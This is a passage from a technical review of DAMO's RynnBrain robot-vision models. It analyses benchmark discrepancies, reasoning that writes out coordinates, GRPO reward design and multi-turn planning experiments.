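A model can score below chance if the wrong options mislead it, and Yang and colleagues did write theirs to look plausible. But when they gave GPT-4o only the text of the question, without the images, it scored between 22% and 23%. That is two or three points below guessing, far less than the 16-point drop that misleading options would have to cause in Qwen3.5.

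Unreadable or missing answers fit the numbers much better. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *S-Agent 2.0*, list the unmodified Qwen3.5-9B at 36.5 on the same test, nearly three times DAMO's figure. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the two teams almost agree, with 31.1 and 29.6, so the disagreement seems specific to how DAMO ran or scored Qwen3.5. If the 9B model was right in 36.5% of the answers that DAMO's software could read, and all other answers counted as wrong, the software read only

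13.4 / 36.5 = 37%

of them.

One possible cause is that the model reached the length limit before it finished answering. According to SiliconFlow's *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B*, a hosting company's page, this model has a "thinking" mode on by default, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Yang and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens. They used a second language model to extract answers that were in the wrong format, but this can't recover an answer that the limit cut off. If larger versions reasoned at greater length, more of their answers would be missing and the score would fall with size. Li and colleagues do not report how many answers were unreadable, so this remains a guess. They could check it by running the three Qwen3.5 models again with thinking switched off.

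The same problem may have affected the February tests, where Qwen3-VL's MMSI score fell from 29.6 at 8B to 21.1 at 30B-A3B. The latter score is again below chance.

### What remains of DAMO's argument

On other spatial tests, unmodified Qwen models improve only slightly with size. In *AirGroundBench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine different views of outdoor scenes, Qwen3.5 scored 52.5 at 27B parameters and 55.2 at 397B. In *MultihopSpatial* (2026), whose questions require several steps of spatial reasoning, Qwen3-VL's ordinary "Instruct" versions rose from 37.8 at 4B to 41.3 at 235B. Yang and colleagues found a similarly small gain with older models on MMSI itself, where the 78B InternVL3 beat the 1B version by only 1.5 points.

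So DAMO has a point that size alone does little for this kind of reasoning, though its evidence that size does harm is weak. Training on spatial data clearly helps at a given size. Gong and colleagues list an MMSI score of 38.1 for a model that the SenseNova project built on Qwen3-VL-8B, seven points more than Qwen3-VL-8B itself. RynnBrain 1.1-9B also beat its base model, by 47.0 to 36.5, but this lead of 10.5 points is less than a third of the one in DAMO's table.

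"Prerequisite" is too strong a word, however, because a model can become good at the task without a separate stage of training for robots. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer general-purpose model, scored 50.4 in the same list without DAMO's training, close to the largest RynnBrain's 52.0, and GPT-6 scored 71.0. These scores don't show that general training is enough, since the models' developers may have included plenty of spatial data.

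### Newer or larger?

The two generations can't be combined into one curve from 2B to 122B, because RynnBrain 1.1 has a newer base model and different training data. The effect of these changes is clearest in the two middle models, which both have about 9 billion parameters. RynnBrain-8B scored 56.6 on MindCube and RynnBrain 1.1-9B scored 86.9, a far larger gain than from any increase in size within the first generation.

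At 2B, however, the new version scored 5.7 points lower than the old one on EmbSpatial, another test of spatial relations. Still, the newer model will often be a better choice than the larger one. RynnBrain 1.1-9B beat the older 30B-A3B by 23.5 points on MindCube, 8.0 on RefSpatial-Bench and 3.2 on trajectories, and it needs less than a third of the storage.

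## Does writing coordinates into its reasoning improve RynnBrain's answers?

Writing coordinates into its reasoning may improve RynnBrain's answers, but DAMO's tests don't settle the question. RynnBrain-CoP-8B, the version that does this, scores 6.7 points higher than the plain RynnBrain-8B on trajectories and 3.4 points higher on areas, but no better on affordance points. It also had extra training on these three tasks, which could explain the gains on its own. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it compares versions of another model trained with and without coordinates in their reasoning.

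### Why put coordinates into reasoning?

Many VLMs write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. If they use only words, "the pillow on the left" may refer to one pillow in one step and another in the next, and a reader can't tell. Dang and colleagues argue that the frame numbers and coordinates in chain-of-point (CoP) reasoning keep it tied to the scene. They also reject two other remedies because models that zoom in on parts of a picture still take little account of the room's layout, and models that generate imagined pictures while reasoning can add things that aren't there.

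The idea is plausible because each token the model writes can draw on all the earlier ones. Once it has written a box around the pillow, it can use those numbers as well as the picture in the steps that follow. But a wrong box can also mislead it. Suppose a model answers correctly 95% of the time after a correct box and 10% of the time after a wrong one. If 90% of its boxes are correct, its overall accuracy is

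0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 86.5%,

but if only 80% are correct, it falls to 78%. A model that is right 85% of the time without any reasoning would gain a little in the first case and lose in the second. RynnBrain-8B drew a good box in a suitable frame for 81.6% of the objects in DAMO's video test, so wrong boxes are a real risk.

### How DAMO made the examples

DAMO trained RynnBrain-CoP-8B from RynnBrain-8B in two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate worked examples. DAMO built these from its existing training questions on areas, affordance points and trajectories, which already had correct answers. It gave each question and the video frames to Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest model in the Qwen3-VL family, which wrote the reasoning steps and put square brackets around things that might need a location, such as white flower-patterned wallpaper. An in-house model then sorted the bracketed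 things into objects and areas.

People reviewed the steps and the sorting. For each marked object or area, they chose the frame that showed it most clearly, then drew a box around the object or placed several points on the area. DAMO inserted the results into the text, with the same labels that RynnBrain uses in its answers. This division of work makes sense because a language model can write the steps cheaply and people are more reliable at marking positions.

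However, the reasoning and the final answer in the training examples came from separate rounds of work. For example, the correct path for a spoon existed before anyone drew the box around the spoon for the reasoning. Reviewers may have noticed obvious contradictions, but Dang and colleagues describe no check that a path starts inside the object's box. If some paths started outside it, the model could have learned that its own paths don't have to start inside the box either.

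Dang and colleagues don't say how many of these examples they used. They trained the model on each example once, with a peak learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ for the language model, five times the rate in RynnBrain-8B's main training.

### Learning from five answers at a time

The second stage was reinforcement learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes five outputs, each with its own reasoning and answer, and a formula gives every answer a reward. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. Older methods such as PPO instead train a second network to estimate how good an answer should be, which takes more memory.

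Suppose the request is to mark a free part of a table, and the correct area is a rectangle with corners at (400, 600) and (700, 800). The reward for areas is

reward = predicted points inside the area / all predicted points.

An answer with the points (450, 650), (520, 700), (680, 780) and (720, 700) earns 0.75, because the last point is too far to the right. GRPO converts the reward into an advantage:

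advantage = (reward − average of the five rewards) / standard deviation of the five rewards.

For five answers with an average reward of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.255, the result could look like this:

| Points inside the area | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 1.00 | +1.57 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.59 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | −0.39 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | −0.39 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | −1.37 |

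Training makes the first two outputs more likely and the other three less likely. To keep the model from changing too much at once, GRPO maximises the average over the five outputs of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) × A) − 0.02 × KL.

A is the advantage, and ρ is the output's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function limits ρ to between 0.8 and 1.28, so raising a good output's probability by more than 28% brings no further benefit in that round. KL measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference version, and the last term penalizes large moves.

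If all five answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question about which answers are better. This happens often with very easy or very hard questions. When a reward can only be 0 or 1 and the model succeeds 95% of the time, all five rewards are equal in 77% of groups. At a success rate of 60%, the share falls to 9%.

DAMO therefore kept questions of medium difficulty, on which an earlier version of the model scored between 40 and 80 out of 100, and added some on which it had picked the wrong frame. The final set had 30,000 questions. The model went through them ten times and produced 1.5 million outputs.

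### What the rewards measure

The area reward doesn't require the points to cover the whole area, so a model can increase its reward by giving fewer points and placing them all near the middle. A single correct point earns the full reward. DAMO's test uses the same formula, so some of the gain on areas could come from giving fewer, safer points. Comparing the number of points before and after this training would show whether that happened.

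For affordance points, DAMO measures the distance in both directions:

D = ½ × (average distance from each predicted point to the nearest correct one + average distance from each correct point to the nearest predicted one).

The reward is exp(−λD), with coordinates scaled to run from 0 to 1. If annotators have marked both handles of a wide drawer, 0.4 apart, and the model points exactly at one, the first average is 0 and the second is 0.2. D is then 0.1, and the reward is 0.90 if λ is 1. The test uses only the first average, so this answer would get full marks.

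Dang and colleagues don't give the value of λ, but it matters less in training than in the tests. When the distances are small, exp(−λD) is close to 1 − λD, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. Rewards of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 therefore lead to the same advantages as 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. This means GRPO can teach a model to aim better even when all five answers score highly, but it also magnifies meaningless differences, such as those that depend on which part of a handle an annotator happened to click.

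The choice of questions may have undone this benefit for affordance points, which could be one reason why their score didn't improve. Under DAMO's generous test formula, an answer in a suitable frame scores below 80 only if it misses by more than 22% of the frame. If DAMO judged each question by a single answer, it removed nearly all the questions on which the model was already close, and so most of the practice in fine aiming. If it averaged several answers, questions on which the model sometimes chose the wrong frame could also have qualified. Dang and colleagues don't say which method they used.

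For trajectories, the reward is exp(−λD) again, where D is the discrete Fréchet distance, as in DAMO's test. With the points evenly spaced along both paths, the software computes

c(i, j) = max(distance from pᵢ to gⱼ, min(c(i − 1, j), c(i, j − 1), c(i − 1, j − 1))),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the points of the predicted path and g₁, g₂ and so on those of the correct one. The value for the last pair of points is the Fréchet distance, the shortest leash with which a person and a dog could walk the two paths. In this invented example with three points per path, the leash can be shortest if they move from point to point together:

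| Part of the path | Predicted | Correct | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.24, 0.28) | (0.20, 0.40) | 0.126 |
| Middle | (0.40, 0.40) | (0.40, 0.40) | 0 |
| End | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.60, 0.40) | 0 |

The Fréchet distance is the largest of the three distances, 0.126, so with λ = 1 the reward is 0.88. The average distance is only 0.042, but accurate later points don't offset the error at the start. This suits a robot, which has to start where the object is. If the model gave the same path in reverse, the Fréchet distance would rise to 0.40 and the reward would fall to 0.67.

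These rewards are calculated only from the final answer, although Dang and colleagues write that they "strictly anchor the model's reasoning in the physical world". GRPO applies one advantage to the whole output, including the reasoning. If the model draws a box around the wrong object but still gives a good answer, training also makes the wrong box more likely.

### A path that starts outside its own box

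In DAMO's showcase example of moving black chopsticks from a container to a metal rack, the model's answer doesn't match its reasoning. In its reasoning, the model draws a bounding box around the chopsticks from (81, 352) to (206, 470) in frame 2 and marks the container with three points just below the box. It then writes that the path starts at the chopsticks, goes up and to the right, and ends on the rack.

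The path in the answer does go to the right, rising and then descending, but it starts at (258, 404), 52 units to the right of the box. In a frame 1280 pixels wide, that would be 67 pixels, enough for a gripper to miss the chopsticks. The coordinates alone don't show whether the box is too far to the left, the path starts too far to the right, or the box covers only part of the chopsticks. The error might lower the score on DAMO's test only slightly, because with λ = 1 a path that starts 0.115 from the correct point, about the distance from this path's start to the centre of the box, could still score 89 out of 100.

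In the pillow example, the model's answer matches the coordinates in its reasoning, but those coordinates don't show how it chose the pillow. It puts the pillow in a box from (213, 185) to (480, 489), and its answer, (347, 369), is well inside the box and almost exactly in the middle horizontally. The request was for the patterned pillow on the far left, so the model had to choose between pillows. It writes that it has found two patterned pillows but gives only one box for both. It then writes that it selects the one on the far left and gives the same box again, so it had already written the location of its choice before the step in which it supposedly chose. It never gives separate coordinates for the other pillow.

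These are only two examples, but DAMO picked them for display, so such mismatches are probably not rare. Software could easily count how often an affordance point or the start of a path falls outside the box in the reasoning, but Dang and colleagues report no such count. A robot could make the same comparison before it moves and ask the model again if they don't match. The written coordinates would be useful for this check even if they did not improve accuracy.

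### Do the written coordinates determine the answer?

Even when the box and the answer agree, the model may not have used the box. It can draw on the video again when it writes the answer, so it could find the pillow once for the reasoning and again for the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, a 2026 paper on written reasoning in general, calls reasoning faithful if the request influences the answer through the written steps rather than a shortcut. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) likewise requires that both the words and the visual evidence in the reasoning causally affect the answer.

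A high test score can't show whether writing coordinates into its reasoning improves RynnBrain's answers. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) points out that a model can answer correctly even when its reasoning steps don't match the picture, and can still answer wrongly when they do.

*Faithful Grounded Visual Reasoning via Learned Proxy-Tokens* (2026) compares the reasoning steps with the answers for a model other than RynnBrain. When the reasoning was correct, the answer was also correct in 76% of cases, and when the reasoning was flawed, the answer was wrong about as often. The paper treats this as a sign that the answer depends on the reasoning. But a dark or crowded picture could cause mistakes in both, so the correlation is weak evidence for that.

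A direct test would change the reasoning but not the video. In the pillow example, a researcher could replace the model's box with one around the other pillow and let the model continue. If the answer moved to the other pillow, the written box would have determined it, whereas an answer still at (347, 369) would mean the model had found the pillow without the box. Dang and colleagues report no such test, but others could run one because DAMO released this model's weights.

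### Comparing RynnBrain-CoP-8B with the plain model

Dang and colleagues compare RynnBrain-CoP-8B only with models from outside the RynnBrain family. The plain RynnBrain-8B's scores are in a separate table, along with those of the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Model | Affordance points | Areas | Trajectories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 56.7 | 20.4 | 46.9 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.9 | 30.0 | 63.4 | 58.8 |
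| RynnBrain-8B | 90.4 | 56.2 | 64.5 | 70.4 |
| RynnBrain-CoP-8B | 90.3 | 59.6 | 71.2 | 73.7 |

Both tables appear to use the same tests, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has identical scores in each. Dang and colleagues also list only one set of prompts and video settings for these tests. They say the models they compare with RynnBrain-CoP-8B had thinking mode switched on, but don't specify the mode for the other table. Comparing the two RynnBrain models therefore seems fair, though some settings may have differed.

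Dang and colleagues suggest that reasoning with coordinates helps RynnBrain-CoP-8B narrow down where to act, noting that it is the only model in their comparison to score above 90 on affordance points. But RynnBrain-8B scores 90.4 without being trained to reason this way. RynnBrain-8B also easily beats the much larger RoboBrain 2.0-32B, which averages 57.7, so RynnBrain-CoP-8B's lead over that model isn't evidence that the reasoning helps either.

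The gain on trajectories is more impressive, and at 6.7 points it is probably too large to be chance. But the plain 8B model was an unusually weak starting point, as even RynnBrain-2B scored 66.6. More practice with the right feedback could also have improved the paths, even without coordinates in the model's reasoning. DAMO's main training included only 6,000 trajectory questions from video among almost 20 million samples, while the two later stages concentrated on trajectories, areas and affordance points. For trajectories and areas, the reward is practically the same as the test score.

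Gemini 3 Pro's results show how much test conditions can matter. In the comparison with RynnBrain-CoP-8B, Gemini scores 50.7 on areas and 60.6 on trajectories, well behind RynnBrain. In the other table, it scores 61.5 and 72.0 and is slightly ahead. Dang and colleagues don't explain the difference, so their claim that RynnBrain-CoP-8B leads on all three tasks depends on which Gemini scores are used.

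### The gap to Qwen3-VL's thinking models

RynnBrain-CoP-8B's average is 32.4 points higher than that of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons in words. The table suggests that most of this gap has causes other than the coordinates, though Dang and colleagues treat gaps like it as proof that reasoning with coordinates is better than reasoning in words alone. Qwen3-VL's thinking version scores 17.4 points below the ordinary one, and DAMO's main training puts RynnBrain-8B 11.6 points above the ordinary one. That leaves 3.3 points for everything DAMO added to make RynnBrain-CoP-8B, including the worked examples, rewards and extra practice as well as the coordinates.

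Reasoning in words may have made Qwen3-VL worse at pointing, but unusable answers could also explain the scores. The thinking version of the 8B model gets 68% of the ordinary version's score on both affordance points and areas, and 74% on trajectories. If about three in ten answers were cut off, unreadable or in the wrong frame, scores would probably fall by similar amounts on all three tasks, as they do here. The 30B-A3B models don't follow this pattern, as the thinking version does slightly better on areas. Dang and colleagues don't report how many answers their software could not read.

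Training three more versions of RynnBrain-8B on the same questions with the same rewards would separate these effects. The first would give only the answer, the second would reason in words before answering, and the third would use the same words with coordinates added. Comparing the second and third would show what the coordinates contribute, and the first would show how much of any improvement comes from training alone.

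### Could RynnBrain do without it?

RynnBrain 1.1-9B, Alibaba DAMO Academy's successor to RynnBrain, reached almost the same scores without a separate chain-of-point version. It scored 90.7 on affordance points, 59.6 on areas and 70.0 on trajectories, an average 0.3 points below RynnBrain-CoP-8B's. Li and colleagues instead mixed data called RynnBrain-Thinking into the main training to match Qwen3.5's reasoning style. They don't describe these data as containing coordinates or say whether the model reasoned before answering in these tests. DAMO's first code example for the model turns thinking off.

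Without special training to write coordinates into its reasoning, RynnBrain 1.1 locates things about as well on DAMO's tests as a model of similar size that had this training. But RynnBrain 1.1 also has a newer base model and more trajectory data, so coordinates in the reasoning may still help.

Leaving out the reasoning would also save time. In the pillow example, the model writes the sofa's four points three times and the pillow's box three times, a total of 36 numbers, before giving an answer of two numbers. The reasoning is perhaps 400 tokens long. On hardware that reads 1,000 GB per second from memory, the 8B model would need at least 7 seconds to write it. That delay may be acceptable before a difficult movement, but not before every small one.

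### An experiment that isolates the coordinates

Zhang and colleagues ran a comparison close to the one missing for RynnBrain. They trained three versions of Google's small Gemma3-4B-IT on the same pictures, questions, answers and reasoning. One reasoned in words only, another added coordinates for boxes around the things it mentioned, and the third used points instead of boxes. The versions with coordinates did better than the original model and the words-only version across two counting tests and four spatial reasoning tests. On spatial reasoning, they matched and sometimes beat a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family.

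To keep the reasoning and coordinates consistent, the team started with reasoning from Qwen models that had led to a correct answer. A language model picked out the relevant objects, and a system built around SAM3, a program that outlines objects, located them. Another step marked where the coordinates should go in the text without access to the numbers, so that a language model could not make them up. This produced 19,909 worked examples with 107,613 locations, an average of more than five per example.

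Unlike DAMO, Zhang and colleagues also rewarded the coordinates in the reasoning. A small VLM matched the objects in each output with the known ones. The model being trained earned a reward for a correct answer, and also for boxes that overlapped the correct ones or points inside the object's outline. The added reward helped most with boxes on spatial questions, while points worked better for counting. DAMO could try this too, since its annotators had already marked the correct boxes and points in its worked examples.

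This is good evidence that coordinates can help, but the versions with coordinates also learned from thousands of correct object locations that the words-only version never received. Their advantage could come partly from having learned to find objects better, rather than from writing down coordinates for each new question. Training a version with coordinates and testing it without them would separate the two effects. The tests also used single pictures and asked for answers such as a number or one of several options, so the benefit may be larger or smaller for pointing in video.

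### Keeping track of the same object

Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a problem much like the one with the chopsticks in *RoboPIN*. A model may correctly analyse one object, giving its coordinates, and then point to a different one in its answer. They attribute this to the lack of any link between sets of coordinates to show that two mentions refer to the same object.

In their format, the model's first mention of an object includes a name, an ID, a picture number and a point. Later mentions use only the ID. If the same object appears in another picture, it gets a new point but keeps its ID. In the pillow example, the two pillows would need separate IDs, so using one box for both would be an obvious error. The model would also not have to repeat the sofa's coordinates.

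Huang and colleagues also reversed DAMO's order for making examples. They located the objects first, gave the positions to the model that wrote the reasoning, and then removed examples with mismatched coordinates or IDs. Their rewards cover the answer, the points in the reasoning and the consistent use of IDs. The resulting 4-billion-parameter model beat MiMo-Embodied-7B, the strongest 7B model in their comparison, by an average of 12% over 14 tests. As with DAMO's comparisons, this lead combines the effects of new data, rewards and format. Using an ID also doesn't guarantee that the model bases its final answer on the right object.

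*GroundingVLN* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that follow directions through a building. According to the paper, most earlier methods reason about single images and lose track of which object is which when the view changes. Its model writes coordinates into each reasoning step and reuses them as the robot moves. RynnBrain-CoP-8B already gives every location in a video a frame number, but that number doesn't show whether a chair in frame 2 is the same one as in frame 5.

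Other work suggests that a model may not need to write out visual evidence. *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space*, from September 2026, first trains a model to reason with intermediate pictures, then trains a second model to reach the same results in words. The second model made fewer reasoning errors than the first and paid more attention to the relevant parts of the image. *Spatial Latent Reasoning for Embodied Reference Understanding* (2026) has a model reason in its internal vectors, without written steps. Neither approach tests coordinates like RynnBrain's, but both raise the possibility that coordinates are most useful during training. If so, a robot could answer quickly without writing them, but its software could no longer compare the reasoning with the answer before the arm moves.

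## How does RynnBrain keep track of a long task?

RynnBrain-Plan, the planning version, keeps track of a long task by holding the conversation about it in the context window, including the request, the pictures so far and every step the model has already given. DAMO needed only a few hundred such conversations to train it, and in DAMO's tests it completed most of the steps in jobs such as tidying a desk. A variant that learned to plan each step from scratch completed nothing on the hardest jobs, which is too poor a result to be explained by forgetting alone.

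### One action at a time

Most robot controllers learn short actions, such as picking up one pen, so an instruction like "Tidy up the desk" is too large for them. RynnBrain-Plan therefore gives the robot one action, waits for it to finish, and uses a new picture to choose the next. DAMO took the idea of planning in short actions from *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), which divided recordings of robots into skills that usually lasted one to three seconds, such as picking up a piece of lettuce.

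DAMO prompts the model to write each action as one complete sentence with positions in it. The sentence can contain an object box, an affordance point and a point in the target area. The base models mark an area with several points, but DAMO requests just one in the planning prompt.

In one of DAMO's test tasks, the robot has to put a desk's thin pens in a holder, line up the thick pens by colour and remove the rubbish. Putting away a single thin pen could take two steps, with these invented coordinates:

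| Step | Instruction | Object box | Affordance point | Target area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up the thin pen | (412, 530), (498, 561) | (455, 546) | – |
| 2 | Put the thin pen in the pen holder | (705, 300), (770, 455) | – | (738, 318) |

If several thin pens lie on the desk, only the box tells the controller which one to take.

### How DAMO annotated the plans

For the planning data, an in-house DAMO model split recordings of long tasks into ordered steps, and people checked the result. Each step then received its box, area points and affordance point. Each sample contains the pictures leading up to a step, the overall request and the correct next step.

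Many of the recordings came from two public collections of robot data, AgiBot World Alpha and Open X-Embodiment. Dang and colleagues turned the recordings into single-turn samples, each with one request and one answer, and added positions to randomly chosen frames. The base models could learn from these samples what a good next step looks like, but not how to continue from a list of their own earlier steps.

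For RynnBrain 1.1, Li and colleagues kept this format and added recordings from the Galaxea collection. These had labels for the individual steps but no overall request, so Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one from the steps. Shi and colleagues had similarly used a VLM to turn a label such as "pick up KitKat" into a request for something sweet. This is an easy way to get requests, but a request written from a list of steps will probably match those steps more neatly than one a person would make.

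### The conversation as memory

The base models' memory consists of video frames, while the planner's conversation also records decisions. Suppose a robot is sorting fruit into two rows and has just picked up the first apple. The latest picture shows the apple in the gripper and two empty spaces, but not which space is meant for apples. If an earlier step of the plan named the space, the model can still read it in the conversation.

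For step k, the model uses everything that came before:

P(step k | request, pictures 1 to k, steps 1 to k − 1).

A planner that starts afresh each time has, in the simplest case, only

P(step k | request, picture k).

In the training conversations, DAMO gave coordinates only for the last frame of each turn. This makes sense because the robot changes the scene as it works. After step 2 in the example, the box from step 1 surrounds an empty patch of desk. The old coordinates are still in the context, so the model has to learn to treat them as a record of what happened and find current positions in the latest frame.

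The conversation records what the planner asked for, which may differ from what the robot did. If the gripper drops the pen on the way to the holder, step 2 remains in the text as if it had worked. The new picture shows the pen on the desk, and the model has to rely on the picture over the text. DAMO's demonstrations came from experts, so they probably contained few such failures, and its planning tests used an executor who rarely failed.

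### When is the latest picture enough?

Planning each step afresh can work well when the scene shows what remains to be done. For example, a robot clearing a table can see which dishes are left. Shi and colleagues built a planner that received only the request and the current camera images, and chose a new instruction about once a second. It could still guide robots through clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries from a shelf.

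According to *KEMO* (2026), which describes a memory system for robot controllers, a controller that uses only the current view struggles to choose the right action when two stages of a task look the same. In an example from *KeyMemVLA* (2026), a robot weighs four boxes one after another, puts each back in its place and then has to pick the heaviest. By then the table looks as it did at the start, so the robot can identify the heaviest box only by remembering the earlier weighings.

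DAMO's four test tasks are more like the table example than the boxes example. Pens in a holder and fruit in a row stay visible, so a good planner could infer most of its progress from the latest picture.

### A person in place of the robot arm

A robot can fail to clear a table because the planner chose the wrong step or because the arm dropped a fork. To separate these causes, DAMO had a person carry out the planner's steps with a hand-held gripper called the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI).

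*Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this gripper, designed for recording demonstrations without a robot. It has two soft 3D-printed fingers, a trigger and a GoPro camera, and weighs 780 grams. DAMO used it in its trials as an arm that almost never fails.

The difference is large in a long task. DAMO's hardest table has nine things to put away: two forks, two pens, two plates, two cups and a piece of rubbish. If each takes one step to pick up and one to put down, that makes 18 actions. An arm that succeeds at 95% of single actions would get through all of them in

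0.95¹⁸ ≈ 40%

of attempts, even with a perfect planner. With a person holding the gripper, nearly all the failures that remain are the planner's.

Shi and colleagues had run the opposite test, in which an expert typed the instructions for the robot to carry out. The robot made hardly any mistakes, so most failures of the full system came from the planner.

A human executor also hides some errors. If the affordance point is two centimetres to the side of the pen, a person who reads "pick up the thin pen" will probably pick it up anyway. Dang and colleagues do not explain how strictly the person had to follow the coordinates. The trials therefore test whether the model chooses sensible steps and orders them well, but give little evidence that a machine could act on the points it predicts.

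### What the training conversations changed

The four tasks were sorting fruit into rows, organising the desk, laying out tableware and clearing a table, each at three levels of difficulty. In the hard fruit task, for example, the model had to make rows on either side of a mug without moving the fruit that was in a bowl. DAMO recorded 100 expert demonstrations for each of the first three tasks and none for clearing the table. Every model attempted every task five times, and trained annotators judged what share of the subtasks it had completed by the end.

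DAMO also trained variants of both models on single-turn samples only. The table gives the average percentage of subtasks that each model completed:

| Task | Level | 8B, single-turn | 30B, single-turn | 8B, multi-turn | 30B, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting fruit | Easy | 72 | 75 | 100 | 85 |
| | Medium | 20 | 30 | 100 | 91 |
| | Hard | 0 | 0 | 75 | 62 |
| Organising a desk | Easy | 60 | 58 | 100 | 84 |
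| | Medium | 0 | 10 | 41 | 92 |
| | Hard | 0 | 0 | 55 | 75 |
| Laying out tableware | Easy | 34 | 28 | 92 | 95 |
| | Medium | 0 | 0 | 61 | 62 |
| | Hard | 0 | 0 | 78 | 75 |
| Clearing a table (unseen) | Easy | 90 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| | Medium | 0 | 0 | 71 | 90 |
| | Hard | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |

Across all twelve rows, multi-turn training on about 300 demonstrations raised the 30B model's average from 25% to 84% and the 8B model's from 23% to 75%. The 30B model rose from 0% to 75% on the hard desk and from 0% to 100% on the hard table.

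The unseen task, clearing a table, mostly recombines objects and actions that are familiar from the demonstrations. The demonstrations of organising a desk included pens, a pen holder, paper cups and rubbish, and those for tableware included cups and presumably plates and forks. Being able to recombine familiar objects and actions is still useful for a planner.

### Why zero is a strange score

Dang and colleagues attribute the gap to memory, writing that the model loses track of the state of the task without the conversation. This can't be the whole explanation, because there is no history to lose before the first step, when a single-turn planner has the same request and the same untidy table as a multi-turn one. Putting away just one of the nine objects on the hard table in each trial would have given the single-turn planner a score of about 11%, but it scored 0% in all five trials.

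The drop from the easy to the medium table is just as odd. The easy table has two forks, two pens, a plate and a pen holder, and the single-turn 30B model completed 95% of the work. The medium table adds a second plate and two cups, and the same model completed none of the work, even though the forks and pens it could handle before were still there.

The annotators may have stopped a trial, or given it no points, after a serious mistake. The single-turn models may also have undone their own work, since the score counts what is complete at the end. The training data could also differ. DAMO may have cut the same 300 demonstrations into separate steps for the single-turn variants, or it may have used only other single-turn samples, in which case these models were never trained on the test tasks. The technical report doesn't settle this or describe how the failed trials went.

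A cleaner experiment would delete parts of the finished multi-turn model's history, first the old pictures and then the old steps. *AgentMem* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) varied the memory of a similar system in this way. That system's planner keeps selected pictures, its earlier instructions and short written facts, and directs a controller that has no history. Written records alone recovered much of the benefit of memory, and old pictures added more. Pointing out targets in the image helped much more when the planner had a memory, which supports DAMO's decision to combine pointing with memory.

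DAMO's ablation is good evidence that training on a few hundred conversations makes RynnBrain a much better planner. It is unknown how much of the gain comes from memory and how much from training on these tasks.

### Does the larger model plan better?

The 30B model has the higher average, but the 8B model scored 9 to 15 points higher at all three levels of fruit sorting. The two are almost level on the three tasks with demonstrations, at 80% and 78%. The 30B model's lead comes mainly from two results, the medium level of the desk task (92% against 41%) and the hard level of the table task (100% against 30%).

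Dang and colleagues attribute the result on the hard table to an "emergent capacity" of the larger model to handle complex, unfamiliar tasks. One task and five trials are weak evidence for such a broad claim. If the score of a single trial typically varies by 25 points, the average of five varies by about 11, and the difference between two such averages by about 16. A gap of 70 points is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the 8B model's lead on fruit could be.

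The difficulty levels are also hard to interpret. Both models did better at laying the table for four people, which DAMO rates as hard, than for three, which it rates as medium. The medium and hard requests for the desk have exactly the same wording, so any difference must be in what was on the desk, which the report does not list.

### Were the rivals given the same chance?

DAMO compared RynnBrain-Plan with Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-30B. On the hard desk task, Gemini and Qwen3-VL completed almost nothing, while RynnBrain-Plan-30B completed 75% of the subtasks. On the hard table task, Gemini reached about 60% and Qwen3-VL less than 10%. Gemini did better than RynnBrain-Plan-30B only on the medium-level task of laying out tableware.

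The comparison seems to have been unequal. DAMO trained RynnBrain-Plan on 100 demonstrations of each of the first three tasks, but nothing in the technical report suggests that either rival was trained on them or given a worked example in its prompt. The rivals probably weren't fine-tuned, since the report says so when DAMO fine-tuned Qwen3-VL for the navigation and robot-arm comparisons. It's also unclear whether the rivals received the conversation so far or had to plan each step without it.

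Shi and colleagues gave the general-purpose model in their comparison more help than Dang and colleagues did. They wrote GPT-4o a detailed prompt listing the most common skills their robot had learned, and had it choose among them. GPT-4o still lost track of the task once the robot started moving, and sometimes told the robot to pick up something new while its gripper was full. Shi and colleagues also ran 20 trials per task, four times as many as Dang and colleagues, and the person who scored them didn't know which system was running. Dang and colleagues don't mention blind scoring, which would matter more in their setup because a person also carried out the steps.

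In DAMO's own ablation, RynnBrain-Plan-30B scored 0% on the hard table without the conversations, well behind Gemini, which suggests how much the demonstrations contributed. The comparison shows that a model trained on this kind of task beats general models that weren't. It doesn't show whether RynnBrain is a better starting point for a planner than Qwen3-VL, which DAMO could test by training Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on the same 300 demonstrations.

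### Tasks that take hours

The conversation grows with every step. At 300 tokens for a picture and perhaps 100 for an instruction with its coordinates, the 18 actions on the hard table need about 7,200 tokens. DAMO's 16,384-token limit for the navigation and chain-of-point versions would allow 40 such steps, or only six if each turn contained eight pictures. DAMO gives no limit for the planner, but a day of housework would fill even Qwen3-VL's full window.

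Long histories can also make a robot brittle, according to *MemER* (Sridhar, Pan and colleagues, 2025), because in use the robot gets into situations that its training histories didn't contain. MemER's planner, built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, chooses a few key frames to keep and combines them with the most recent ones. It outperformed earlier methods on three real-robot tasks that required minutes of memory. *KeyMemVLA* is more selective and keeps four frames from a recording of 1,316, each from the end of an important step.

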